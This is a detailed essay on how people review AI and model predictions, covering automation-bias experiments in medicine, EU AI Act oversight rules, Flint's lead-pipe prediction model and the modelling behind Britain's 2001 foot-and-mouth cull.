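*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in Spain in which 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with AI and some without. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of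 the time. Physicians who could not see the suggestion made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, so the first figure alone overstates how much physicians relied on the AI. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the unaided physicians could not look anything up, which probably exaggerates the AI's benefit.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes closest to disease-risk scoring, because trainee radiologists saw an estimated risk of breast cancer with each case. The trainees chose the right next step in 84.0% of 150 assessments when the estimate was right and 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Junior trainees accounted for most of the drop.

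*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that correct AI feedback helped readers more than incorrect feedback hurt them. Compared with their first answers, readers gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 and lost 9.6. On those figures, the feedback would help readers as a whole if it was right more than about 26% of the time, but students only if it was right more than 42% of the time.

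Clinicians also reject correct advice from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of examinations for a precancerous condition of the esophagus, examiners disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than others to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it.

Earlier experiments had found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of images that radiologists rated correctly fell as follows.

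| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No real product was involved, and people who have seen 10 perfect answers have a strong reason to trust the eleventh. But people have the same reason to trust a disease model that has performed well for a season.

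In experiments on criminal justice scores, changing the displayed score moved people's own predictions towards it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of judges in Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny did the opposite, correcting low scores more than high ones. Perhaps reviewers resist the error they would find harder to defend afterwards, which for a child-welfare worker is leaving a child in danger.

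### Judging first, and being made to wait

Asking people for their judgement before they see a risk score may keep a wrong score from swaying them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on "cognitive forcing", which includes this method and others that delay or withhold the advice. In one-off decisions, forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* studied face matching and found that wrong predictions sharply lowered performance. It describes the evidence for judging first as promising but preliminary, while Fogliato and colleagues call the results mixed.

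People who judge a case before seeing a prediction can still change their minds, and they should be able to. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the AI's answer. When the two disagreed, clinicians accepted the AI's answer 79.2% of the time. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. The AI had agreed with the clinician's right answer in 33 of those 46 cases, so bad advice could explain at most 13. When clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right only 31.7% of the time.

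If a first judgement took five minutes, the method would add nine and a half hours of work a month for the health officer with 114 alerts. That might be feasible for a cholera team, but not for reviewers facing millions of data points. An agency could instead ask for first judgements on a random sample, which would still show how its reviewers compare with the model.

Simply making people pause has worked less well. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has nothing to check or does not want to check.

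### Showing uncertainty

Warning people that a prediction is uncertain can lower their trust without improving their judgement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people accept less advice but did not make them more accurate, so they must have rejected good advice along with bad. In another study, showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Telling a health officer that the model is unsure about a district is useful only if the officer has another way to assess the risk there.

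The best recent result came from giving physicians more information about the advice they received. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

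The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light also works only if the other models don't make the same mistake as the first. Planted errors are probably easy to detect this way, since none of the other models had made them. But if outbreak models all used the same faulty case counts, a badly wrong forecast could get a green light.

### Giving reasons

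*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how seeing an AI's reasons affects how often people accept its right and wrong advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each type of data, with explanations. The fuller display raised the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 43.8% to 35.4%.

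The fuller display helped overall because most of the advice was right, but most outbreak alerts may be wrong. The table applies the same rates to the health officer's alerts, 14% of which are right.

| What people see | Right responses if 75% of advice is right | Right responses if 14% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Separate advice and explanations | 66.9% | 41.3% |

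The explanations that helped in the experiment would make the officer's decisions worse. Real reviewers would probably learn to reject more alerts if six in seven were false, so the exact figures would differ. But an agency should not assume that a display will help with rare outbreaks just because it helped in a test where most of the advice was correct.

Some explanations help people catch errors. *AI Watchdog* reviews research, covering five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. By this standard, "rainfall raised the score" is a poor explanation because the officer cannot easily tell whether it should have, but "this score assumes no rain since January" is a good one because anyone in the district knows whether it has rained.

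### Training, experience and planted errors

The 20 hours of training in the Pakistani trial did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the training. Experience in the work itself seems to offer more protection. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But experts may also reject more of the right advice, as some did in the gullet examinations.

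People who see a bad tool's results do not necessarily learn to distrust it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system falsely labeled some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians saw that these patients recovered at the same rate as the others, yet they kept giving them the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the treatment had no effect. Health officers have even less evidence to learn from, because they rarely find out what happened after they dismissed an alert.

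An agency can test its reviewers' vigilance by planting errors in the material they review, as the trials did. Airport security services similarly project images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens. A health agency might change one district's rainfall to zero and count how many reviewers object before the recommendation goes any further. It would also have to include strong, correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

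The test needs more cases than an agency might expect. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planting errors in half of the cases, as the two ChatGPT trials did, would soon make reviewers more alert than usual, but if errors were planted as rarely as real faults occur, the test would take years to produce a result. Someone must also make sure that no false alert reaches a spraying team. None of the trials tested whether planted errors keep people vigilant, so for now planting errors is better justified as a way to measure review than as a way to improve it.

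### When people with AI beat either alone

Review can catch some errors and still make decisions worse. Across all versions of the display in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of trials and right advice in 20.8%. They responded correctly in 63.9% of trials, but would have been correct in 75% if they had accepted all the advice. About a third of their overrides were correct, slightly better than the quarter expected from overriding at random. In a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

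Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Losses tended to appear in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, had better results. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were more accurate to begin with, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

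Later clinical evidence is similar. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone, or whichever of the two was better alone. As models improve, human review will reduce accuracy on more tasks, unless reviewers have information that the model lacks.

The best field evidence in favour of human review comes from child-protection workers, who do have information that the score lacks. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score for only some families. The score used only past records, while the teams also had the new allegation. When teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They did not simply investigate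 the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through each family's history and had more time to discuss what had changed.

Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a comparison group in which the algorithm alone decided. Workers also had aims besides accuracy. In Allegheny, they investigated 62% of referrals involving Black children and 53% of other referrals, a gap of 9 points. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 15 points.

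*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a larger study, found smaller effects. Because of a technical constraint, one county could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, had no such effect for higher-risk ones, and mattered less over time. Attention to the Rhode Island neighbourhoods that PROVIDENT highlighted also faded. An agency that tests a tool only in its first six months may therefore overestimate both its benefits and the danger of over-reliance.

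### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

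Article 14's awareness requirement is modest, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Many of the physicians in Pakistan followed the planted errors even though they had been taught to evaluate AI output critically.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

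Most of the tools that health agencies use to decide where to act would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The annex lists systems that sort emergency patients, decide who is eligible for public healthcare, or assess the health risk posed by a person entering the EU. Software that predicts an individual patient's illness may count as a medical device and fall under the later date. District maps of dengue or cholera risk assess places rather than people, and nothing on the list clearly covers them. A wrong map could lead an agency to send vaccines to the wrong district, but Article 14 would not require the agency to ensure that anyone could overrule the map.

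Some critics doubt such a duty would help. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies do harm by letting an agency defend a flawed tool on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the managers who bought the tool or the company that built it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* raises a different problem. Overseers may work against the agency's goals for the system because they have their own aims or lack the information they need.

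Supporters of human oversight reply that it sometimes works, and that without it, decisions about the Allegheny families whose risk was underestimated would have rested on the score alone. Besides the oversight required by Article 14, the Act makes developers of high-risk systems meet separate requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. On this view, a person who can override the tool is a last defence, not an excuse for a bad tool. This is a fair argument for a tool like Allegheny's, where workers had the caller's account, the original records and years of practice, but it is much weaker when an official sees only a coloured map and has ten minutes to approve it.

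Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they adopt the tool. He does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms. A health agency could gather that evidence by replaying past outbreaks with planted errors. It would have to do this between epidemics, because nobody will have time once cases are rising.

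## Lead pipes in Flint: a city sets its model aside

Agencies rarely learn whether a prediction they set aside was right. Flint, Michigan, is an exception, because crews dug up thousands of pipes while the city was using a model's predictions and thousands more after it stopped. Comparing the results from the two periods gives a fairly direct measure of what the city lost by setting the model aside.

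The model predicted a cause of poisoning rather than illness itself. In April 2014, a state-appointed manager switched Flint's water supply to the Flint River to save money, and the city failed to treat the water to make it less corrosive. Lead leached from the service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water mains. Flint went back to Detroit's water after 18 months, but the lead pipes remained and nobody knew which homes had them. The city set out to replace every line made of lead or galvanized steel, and the counts of hazardous lines below include both.

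### A probability for every home

Flint's records consisted of more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps. About a quarter of the lines they listed as copper were not copper throughout. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes the model that Jacob Abernethy, Eric Schwartz and other researchers built to fill the gaps. Its inputs were the age, value and location of each property, the city's records, water tests, and state inspections of the part of the pipe visible in basements. Machine-learning software based on decision trees used these to estimate the probability that each home had a hazardous line. A second statistical layer adjusted the results by precinct, relying more on the citywide pattern in precincts where crews had dug few holes.

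The model ranked homes well, with an average AUROC of 0.939. In a test on 1,606 homes, it classified 91.6% correctly, but calling every line hazardous would have been right about 78% of the time because about 78% of the homes in the data had hazardous lines.

The paper gives a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but these seem to be swapped, since it also reports that the model identified 97% of hazardous lines. If so, the model would have classified about 300 of the test homes as safe, and about 37 of them (one in eight) would have had a hazardous line. That share would be lower in areas with less lead. Still, a low score was a reason to dig elsewhere first but didn't prove that a home was safe.

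### Learning from each hole

Crews first dug at homes where they expected to find lead, so their early results were a poor guide to the rest of the city. In the pilot, 33 of 36 homes had hazardous lines, and in the next phase crews found lead in 165 of 171 excavations. In November 2016, the researchers used early results and the city's records to estimate that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing. The city eventually replaced about 11,600. Vacant homes may explain part of the difference, but the early sample probably explains much of it.

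The researchers therefore asked for cheap inspections across the whole city. A hydrovac truck loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up, exposing the pipe through a small hole for as little as $250. The researchers chose some homes at random and others because the result would be informative. Their proposed method would favour homes with a predicted probability of lead near 70%, because finding lead at a home already rated at 99% adds very little information. They refitted the model after each round. Lead pipes found this way were removed, and every inspection, even one that found copper, improved the predictions for similar homes.

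Inspecting first also saved money. A full excavation that found copper cost about $2,500, so a $250 inspection was worthwhile if the chance of a safe line was above 10%. In practice the threshold was nearer 13%, because pavement blocked the hydrovac in a fifth to a quarter of attempts.

Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that the model influenced inspections more than it influenced the choice of homes for replacement, which was politically harder. Some of the programme's early success must have come from simpler knowledge, such as which neighbourhoods were old. In a simulation using homes that crews had already checked, following the model throughout would have meant finding a hazardous line on 98% of replacement visits instead of 81%, and each replacement would have cost about 11% less.

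### From 70% to 15%

The share of digs in Flint that found hazardous lines, known as the hit rate, fell from about 70% in the period up to September 2017 to 15% in 2018, counting every home that crews checked. The 70% figure comes from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a republished article by the journalist Alexis Madrigal. Other accounts often give a fall from about 80% to 15%, as does BlueConduit, the company that grew out of the researchers' work. The 81% in the 2018 paper isn't comparable with the 15% because it counts only visits intended to replace a line.

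The table uses Madrigal's counts for the first two periods. Subtracting those counts from the totals in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) gives approximate figures for the third.

| Period | Homes checked | Hazardous lines found | Hit rate | Homes checked per line found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
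| To the end of 2017, with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 2018 to mid-December, without it | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% | 6.7 |
| Mid-December 2018 to October 2020, mostly with it | 6,742 | 1,941 | 29% | 3.5 |

In 2018, crews checked about 5.3 more homes for each hazardous line they found than they had before. At the earlier rate, they would have found the same 1,567 lines by checking about 2,200 homes, 8,300 fewer than they did. Those extra checks cost between about $2.5 million, if all were hydrovac inspections at $300 each, and about $21 million, if all were full excavations.

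The hit rate would have fallen in any case, because crews had already worked through many of the areas with the most lead. After 2017 the city replaced only about 5,400 more lines, so even perfect predictions could not have produced a hit rate much above 50% over 10,531 homes. If every line that the city later disconnected without replacing was also hazardous, the limit would be 64%. The actual rate of 15% was well below both limits, and the results from individual wards help to explain why.

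From January to August 2018, crews checked 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found 46 hazardous lines, a hit rate of 4%. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted a rate of 80%, they checked only 163 homes and found 156. If the Fifth Ward had enough unchecked homes, moving 500 checks there from the Second Ward would have found about 400 lines instead of 19, even at the model's lower predicted rate. The city had stopped using the predictions, and it also failed to learn from its own digs, which by the summer were enough to show the difference between the wards.

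### Why the city stopped

A bad handover is part of the explanation. The engineering firm AECOM was supposed to take over in October 2017, but its $5 million contract was not signed until 28 December, after the previous managers had left. Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, told Madrigal that the firm had received only a heat map of the city. Schwartz said his team had offered a database with a score for every address, and that Wong had not answered any of the five emails Schwartz sent between January and May.

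The city also wanted work in every ward. According to Wong, it didn't want to explain to a council member why crews weren't working in that member's district. AECOM drew ten zones across Flint and initially assigned 600 addresses in each. Mayor Karen Weaver later decided that crews should dig at every house in the areas where they worked, instead of skipping those with low scores. She said residents had complained, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine."

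Their complaints were understandable. A map from BlueConduit (2022) shows homes with a 91% chance of a hazardous line beside and across the street from homes at 14% and 12%. A family at 14% would watch a crew replace the neighbours' pipe and leave, even though their own line had a one-in-seven chance of being hazardous. They would also have to trust a government that had wrongly told them the water was safe. Wong doubted that residents would trust a computer model, and he may well have been right.

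Weaver also stopped the use of hydrovacs in mid-2018, after crews found lead that the small holes had hidden in some lines that appeared to be copper. She wanted a "100 percent guarantee", and full excavation came closer to one. But the change made each check several times more expensive just as crews were digging in areas with little lead. At the Second Ward's hit rate, crews would spend about $64,000 digging up copper lines for each hazardous line they found by full excavation.

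### Overriding a prediction and changing the goal

An official who overrides a prediction thinks it is wrong. For example, a crew chief who had seen a plumber's receipt for a new copper line might reasonably skip a home with a 91% score, and digging would show whether the chief was right. Flint's officials mostly did not dispute where the lead was, but they wanted to reach every ward and give every household a definite answer, which is a different goal from removing as much lead as possible as soon as possible.

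Judged by the speed of removal, Flint is a clear case of under-reliance, since the model was broadly right and following it would have found more lead sooner. But a low hit rate doesn't show that the officials' goal of checking every home was mistaken, because most of the city's lines are copper and most holes would therefore expose copper. Crews would have had to dig many of those holes anyway, because the settlement of a lawsuit over Flint's water later required the city to excavate at all of its roughly 28,400 eligible homes. The main harm of the 2018 policy was that families with lead lines waited longer while crews dug at homes with copper lines to reassure the residents.

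Flint could have defended that choice if it had been open about it. At a public meeting in February 2018, Weaver introduced AECOM as the company that would accelerate the work, and AECOM's published plan was to "efficiently identify and replace" 6,000 lines a year. Bridge Michigan reported that the city had stopped seeking the researchers' help "for reasons that remain unknown". The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that represented residents in the lawsuit, complained that the city could not explain how it was choosing where to dig. Nobody had described the trade-off to residents of the Fifth Ward, so they had no chance to object to it.

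Officials counted progress in a way that helped hide the trade-off. The 2017 settlement required excavations at a minimum of 18,000 homes, and a copper line counted towards that total as much as a lead one. In December 2018, Weaver could say that the programme was a year ahead of schedule. NRDC objected in *City Misleads Flint Residents* that she was highlighting the number of excavations when more than 80% of that year's had been at homes with copper lines.

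Under the policy, the Second Ward received more than seven times as many checks as the Fifth. Crews may have finished part of the Fifth Ward in 2017, but the model still predicted the most remaining lead there.

The city could have kept the model and still had most of what it wanted by promising to dig at every home, starting with those that had the highest scores. Everyone would still have received a definite answer, though families with copper lines would have waited longer. Digging house by house along a street saves travel time, which the researchers' cost estimates ignored, but that can't justify sending crews to whole blocks where they kept finding no lead pipes. The complaint about the neighbour's house would have remained, but giving each family a date for its own excavation might have answered it better than giving them a probability.

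### Back to the model

The state, which was paying for the work, said it would suspend payments because of how the city had managed the programme. In February 2019, the parties to the lawsuit agreed that the city would return to the model, and the court approved the change in March. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* (2019) describes a priority list of up to 5,200 addresses with the highest predicted risk, where the city had to finish work before digging almost anywhere else. The final list had about 4,000. The agreement used the model only to set the order of work, and the city still had to check the remaining eligible homes afterwards.

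The researchers reported that the hit rate then rose from 15% to 70%, according to BlueConduit's *MLive*, a summary of a local news report. The 70% rate can apply to only part of the work, because at that rate crews would have found the 1,941 lines in the table's last row by checking about 2,800 homes, and they checked more than 6,700. One would expect a lower average once crews moved on from the priority list. Even a temporary rise to 70% is strong evidence that there was plenty of lead to find in 2018.

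The researchers and NRDC also worked on a public map of the lines. BigDATAwire's *How Data Science Is Fighting the Flint Water Crisis* (2020) reports that residents who clicked on their home saw a short paragraph, rather than a database entry, explaining what was known about its pipes. The map addressed the problem of trust more directly than digging in low-risk areas did, but the article gives no evidence of whether residents believed it.

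In 2020, the city largely reversed its position of two years earlier and asked to skip nearly all of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods because its records suggested that they were too new to have lead lines. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them. Earlier excavations had found hazardous lines at three of eight homes in those neighbourhoods, but at only two of 100 homes elsewhere that records dated to 2000 or later. Judge David Lawson ordered the city to dig, holding that the likelihood of finding lead determined only how urgent the work was, not whether the city had to do it.

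The model could not solve the programme's other problems. The pandemic interrupted the work, some owners refused access or never replied, and the city fell behind on contacting residents and repairing their property. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* records that the court found the city in contempt in March 2024. In July 2025, about five years late, crews completed the replacements that the settlement required, but they had found roughly 500 more lead lines during the work. They removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to EGLE's *ICYMI* (2026), a statement from Michigan's environment department.

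None of these accounts estimates how much lead residents drank because of the delay. EGLE reports that Flint's water has met the federal lead standard since July 2016, which suggests that residents were exposed to much less lead than during the crisis. This is only partly reassuring because the city took too few samples from verified high-risk homes in three successive testing periods in 2019 and 2020.

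By the end, crews had dug at about 31,930 addresses. The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* lists 11,600 replaced lines, 18,950 copper lines and 1,380 that crews disconnected from the water system. Some of the disconnected lines belonged to owners who had refused an inspection or whom the city could not find. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that anyone who wants the water back will have to pay for the inspection and any new pipe.

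## Pre-emptive culling in the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic

When British officials acted on predictions of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, they killed the animals, so nobody could find out afterwards whether a particular herd would have fallen ill. In Flint, by contrast, a crew that dug in the wrong place could see at once that the pipe was copper.

Foot-and-mouth is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. It causes blisters and lameness and rarely kills adult animals, but an outbreak closes a country's export markets. The traditional way to stop an outbreak is to kill the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms with a known link to an infected one. In March 2001, the British government added the contiguous cull, the killing of all susceptible animals on farms next to infected ones without waiting for signs of disease. The models behind this policy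 simulated how the virus spread between farms and did not use machine learning, but few disease predictions have led to irreversible action on such a scale.

### From the first case to the cull

Vets confirmed the first case at an abattoir in Essex on 20 February. According to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), at least 57 farms already had the virus, which infected sheep had carried across the country through livestock markets. The Ministry of Agriculture banned all livestock movements on 23 February, but by then the virus had probably spread to another 62 farms.

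| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | The ministry's modelling team warns that two-thirds of infected farms may be undetected at any time |
| 13 March | The ministry sends its data to researchers at Imperial College, Edinburgh and Cambridge |
| 15 March | The ministry approves a cull of sheep within 3 km of infected farms in north Cumbria and southwest Scotland |
| 21 March | Epidemiologists warn that there could be about 1,000 new cases a day by mid-May |
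| 23 March | The government decides on the contiguous cull |
| 27 March | Targets take effect: 24 hours to cull an infected farm, 48 hours for its neighbours |
| 30 March | Daily confirmed cases peak |
| 26 April | The ministry allows vets to spare some cattle and rare breeds |
| 30 September | Vets confirm the last case |

The government adopted the cull only ten days after the researchers received the data. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), the report of the official Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, states that a scientific advisory group first met 35 days into the crisis, which would be a few days after the decision. It calls decision-making in this period "haphazard and messy", especially over how to extend the culling.

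In Vet Times' *Lessons to be learned from foot and mouth outbreaks*, one of the group's two foot-and-mouth specialists from the Pirbright animal-health laboratory recalls that four teams of modellers dominated the group and that he and his colleague were "spectators" for long periods. The two specialists accepted the 24-hour target for infected farms, and were most concerned about the Imperial College model that drove the wider policy.

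Britain pre-emptively culled about four farms for every infected one. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) lists 2,026 infected farms, 250 suspected cases and 8,570 farms culled pre-emptively. The pre-emptive total includes 3,619 contiguous farms, according to *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008). Most of the others were dangerous contacts or sheep farms in the 3 km zones. Britain slaughtered more than four million animals to control the disease, and over two million more for welfare reasons, such as when farmers could not move them to fresh pasture.

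### The case for culling neighbours

The modellers based their argument on the reproduction number, R, here the average number of farms that each infected farm infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

In the models, an infected farm can pass on the virus before anyone reports signs of disease. If it infects another farm every four days on average, and slaughter teams arrive six days after it becomes infectious, it infects an average of 6 / 4 = 1.5 farms (R = 1.5). At that rate, 100 infected farms lead to 150 more, then 225. If the teams arrive after four days, R falls to 1 and the epidemic stops growing. If they also kill the animals on neighbouring farms, and so remove 30% of newly infected farms before these can infect others, R falls to 0.7, and 100 infected farms lead to 70 more, then 49. Culling animals on neighbouring farms that have not caught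 the virus also helps, because it leaves fewer farms nearby to infect.

These figures are invented, but the real advice followed the same reasoning. Separate analyses by the ministry's team and by researchers at Imperial College and Cambridge showed that farms within 1.5 km of an infected one had a 17% chance of later becoming infected. The Imperial team advised against waiting for vets on patrol to find cases, because the vets would inevitably miss some. The team predicted that about three-quarters of farms in affected areas would be infected and culled if nothing changed, compared with a fifth if culling teams met the 24-hour and 48-hour targets.

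The 2008 paper by Tildesley and colleagues sets out an updated version of one of the models used during the epidemic. The rate at which infected farm *i* infects farm *j* is

rate = susceptibility of *j* × infectiousness of *i* × *K*(distance between them)

*K* falls as distance grows, and the researchers estimated it from investigations of how farms had caught the virus. Susceptibility depends on the number and species of animals. In Cumbria, the worst-hit county, it was

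(number of sheep)^0.20 + 5.7 × (number of cattle)^0.41

A farm with 100 sheep scores 2.5 and one with 100 cattle scores 38, so at the same distance from an infected farm, the cattle farm is about 15 times as likely to catch the virus on a given day. The infected farm keeps spreading the virus at this rate until its animals are dead, so delays in reporting and slaughter lead to more infections.

### The critics' objections

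Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, object that "unvalidated predictive models" drove the culling policy. Kitching had been the other Pirbright specialist on the advisory group, so the dispute was partly between its own members. Thrusfield, in *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*, is more specific, complaining among other things that the models relied on inaccurate farm records, data from dissimilar epidemics and improbable biological assumptions.

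The modellers' papers support the complaint about farm records. Of the 188,496 livestock farms in their data, only 142,496 had taken part in the June 2000 census, and animal numbers change during the year. The records gave each farm a single location, usually the farmhouse, although many farms consisted of scattered fields. As a result, farms with houses 3 km apart might share a fence, and animals on farms that appeared adjacent might never come near each other. The forecasts were also changing quickly. By 29 March, six days after the government adopted the cull, new data and refinements to the Imperial model had lowered its worst-case forecast from about 1,000 cases a day to about 400.

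The critics' most serious objection is about timing. Animals are infected some days before vets confirm the disease, so infections peak before confirmed cases do. The ministry's epidemiologists later estimated that infections had peaked 11 days before confirmed cases, around 18 March. *Destructive tension*, by Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, concludes that traditional methods had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. At a debate summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), a speaker cited the epidemiologist Richard Doll's rule that an effect must follow its cause at an appropriate interval. If these dates are right, a cull that began on 27 March cannot have caused infections to start falling.

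Pre-emptive culling could still have shortened the epidemic, because a peak in infections shows only that R had fallen to about 1. When R is below 1, a neighbouring farm with an undetected infection will, if it is not culled, start a chain of infection that eventually includes 1 / (1 − R) farms on average, counting itself. Culling the neighbour loses one farm for certain. By the same logic as the cost-loss rule for dengue, culling therefore saves farms on average if the neighbour's chance of infection is greater than 1 − R.

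| R | Farms lost if one infected neighbour is spared | Cull if the chance of infection exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |

If 17% of neighbouring farms were infected, as the modellers estimated, culling them was worthwhile only if R was above 0.83. If only 3% were infected, R would have had to be above 0.97. The calculation leaves out the benefit of having fewer farms to infect and the further culls that each new case would trigger, both of which would strengthen the argument for culling. Even so, the decision depended on how far R had fallen by late March, which officials could not tell at the time because many of the farms infected that week had not yet reported any disease.

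### The modellers' replies

The modellers reply mainly by simulating the epidemic without the contiguous cull. The University of Warwick, where some of them worked, says that sparing uninfected farms would have led to a much larger and longer outbreak. However, its illustration assumes that teams culled only infected farms, so it also leaves out the dangerous-contact culls that were part of traditional control. The comparison in the 2009 study by Tildesley and colleagues is fairer because it keeps the other culls at their 2001 levels and changes only what happens to contiguous farms.

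| Contiguous farms culled | Farms losing livestock (95% range) | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Some, lowest-risk first | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Some, at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| All | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | 220 |

On average, Britain lost about 2,500 more farms in the simulations without the contiguous cull than in the real epidemic, and the simulated epidemics lasted four months longer. But the real total falls within the range for those simulations, so one epidemic is not enough to tell which row of the table applied to Britain. The comparison also doesn't address the criticism that the model misrepresents how the virus spreads, since every row except the last comes from that model.

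The accuracy of the early forecasts doesn't show whether the contiguous cull reduced the number of cases. In March, the ministry's team predicted that the epidemic could reach 4,000 cases, and that contiguous culling and faster slaughter might halve it. The final count was 2,026. However, on 12 March, before anyone had adopted the contiguous cull, ministry scientists had tentatively predicted a total of 1,000 to 2,000 cases, which was almost as close.

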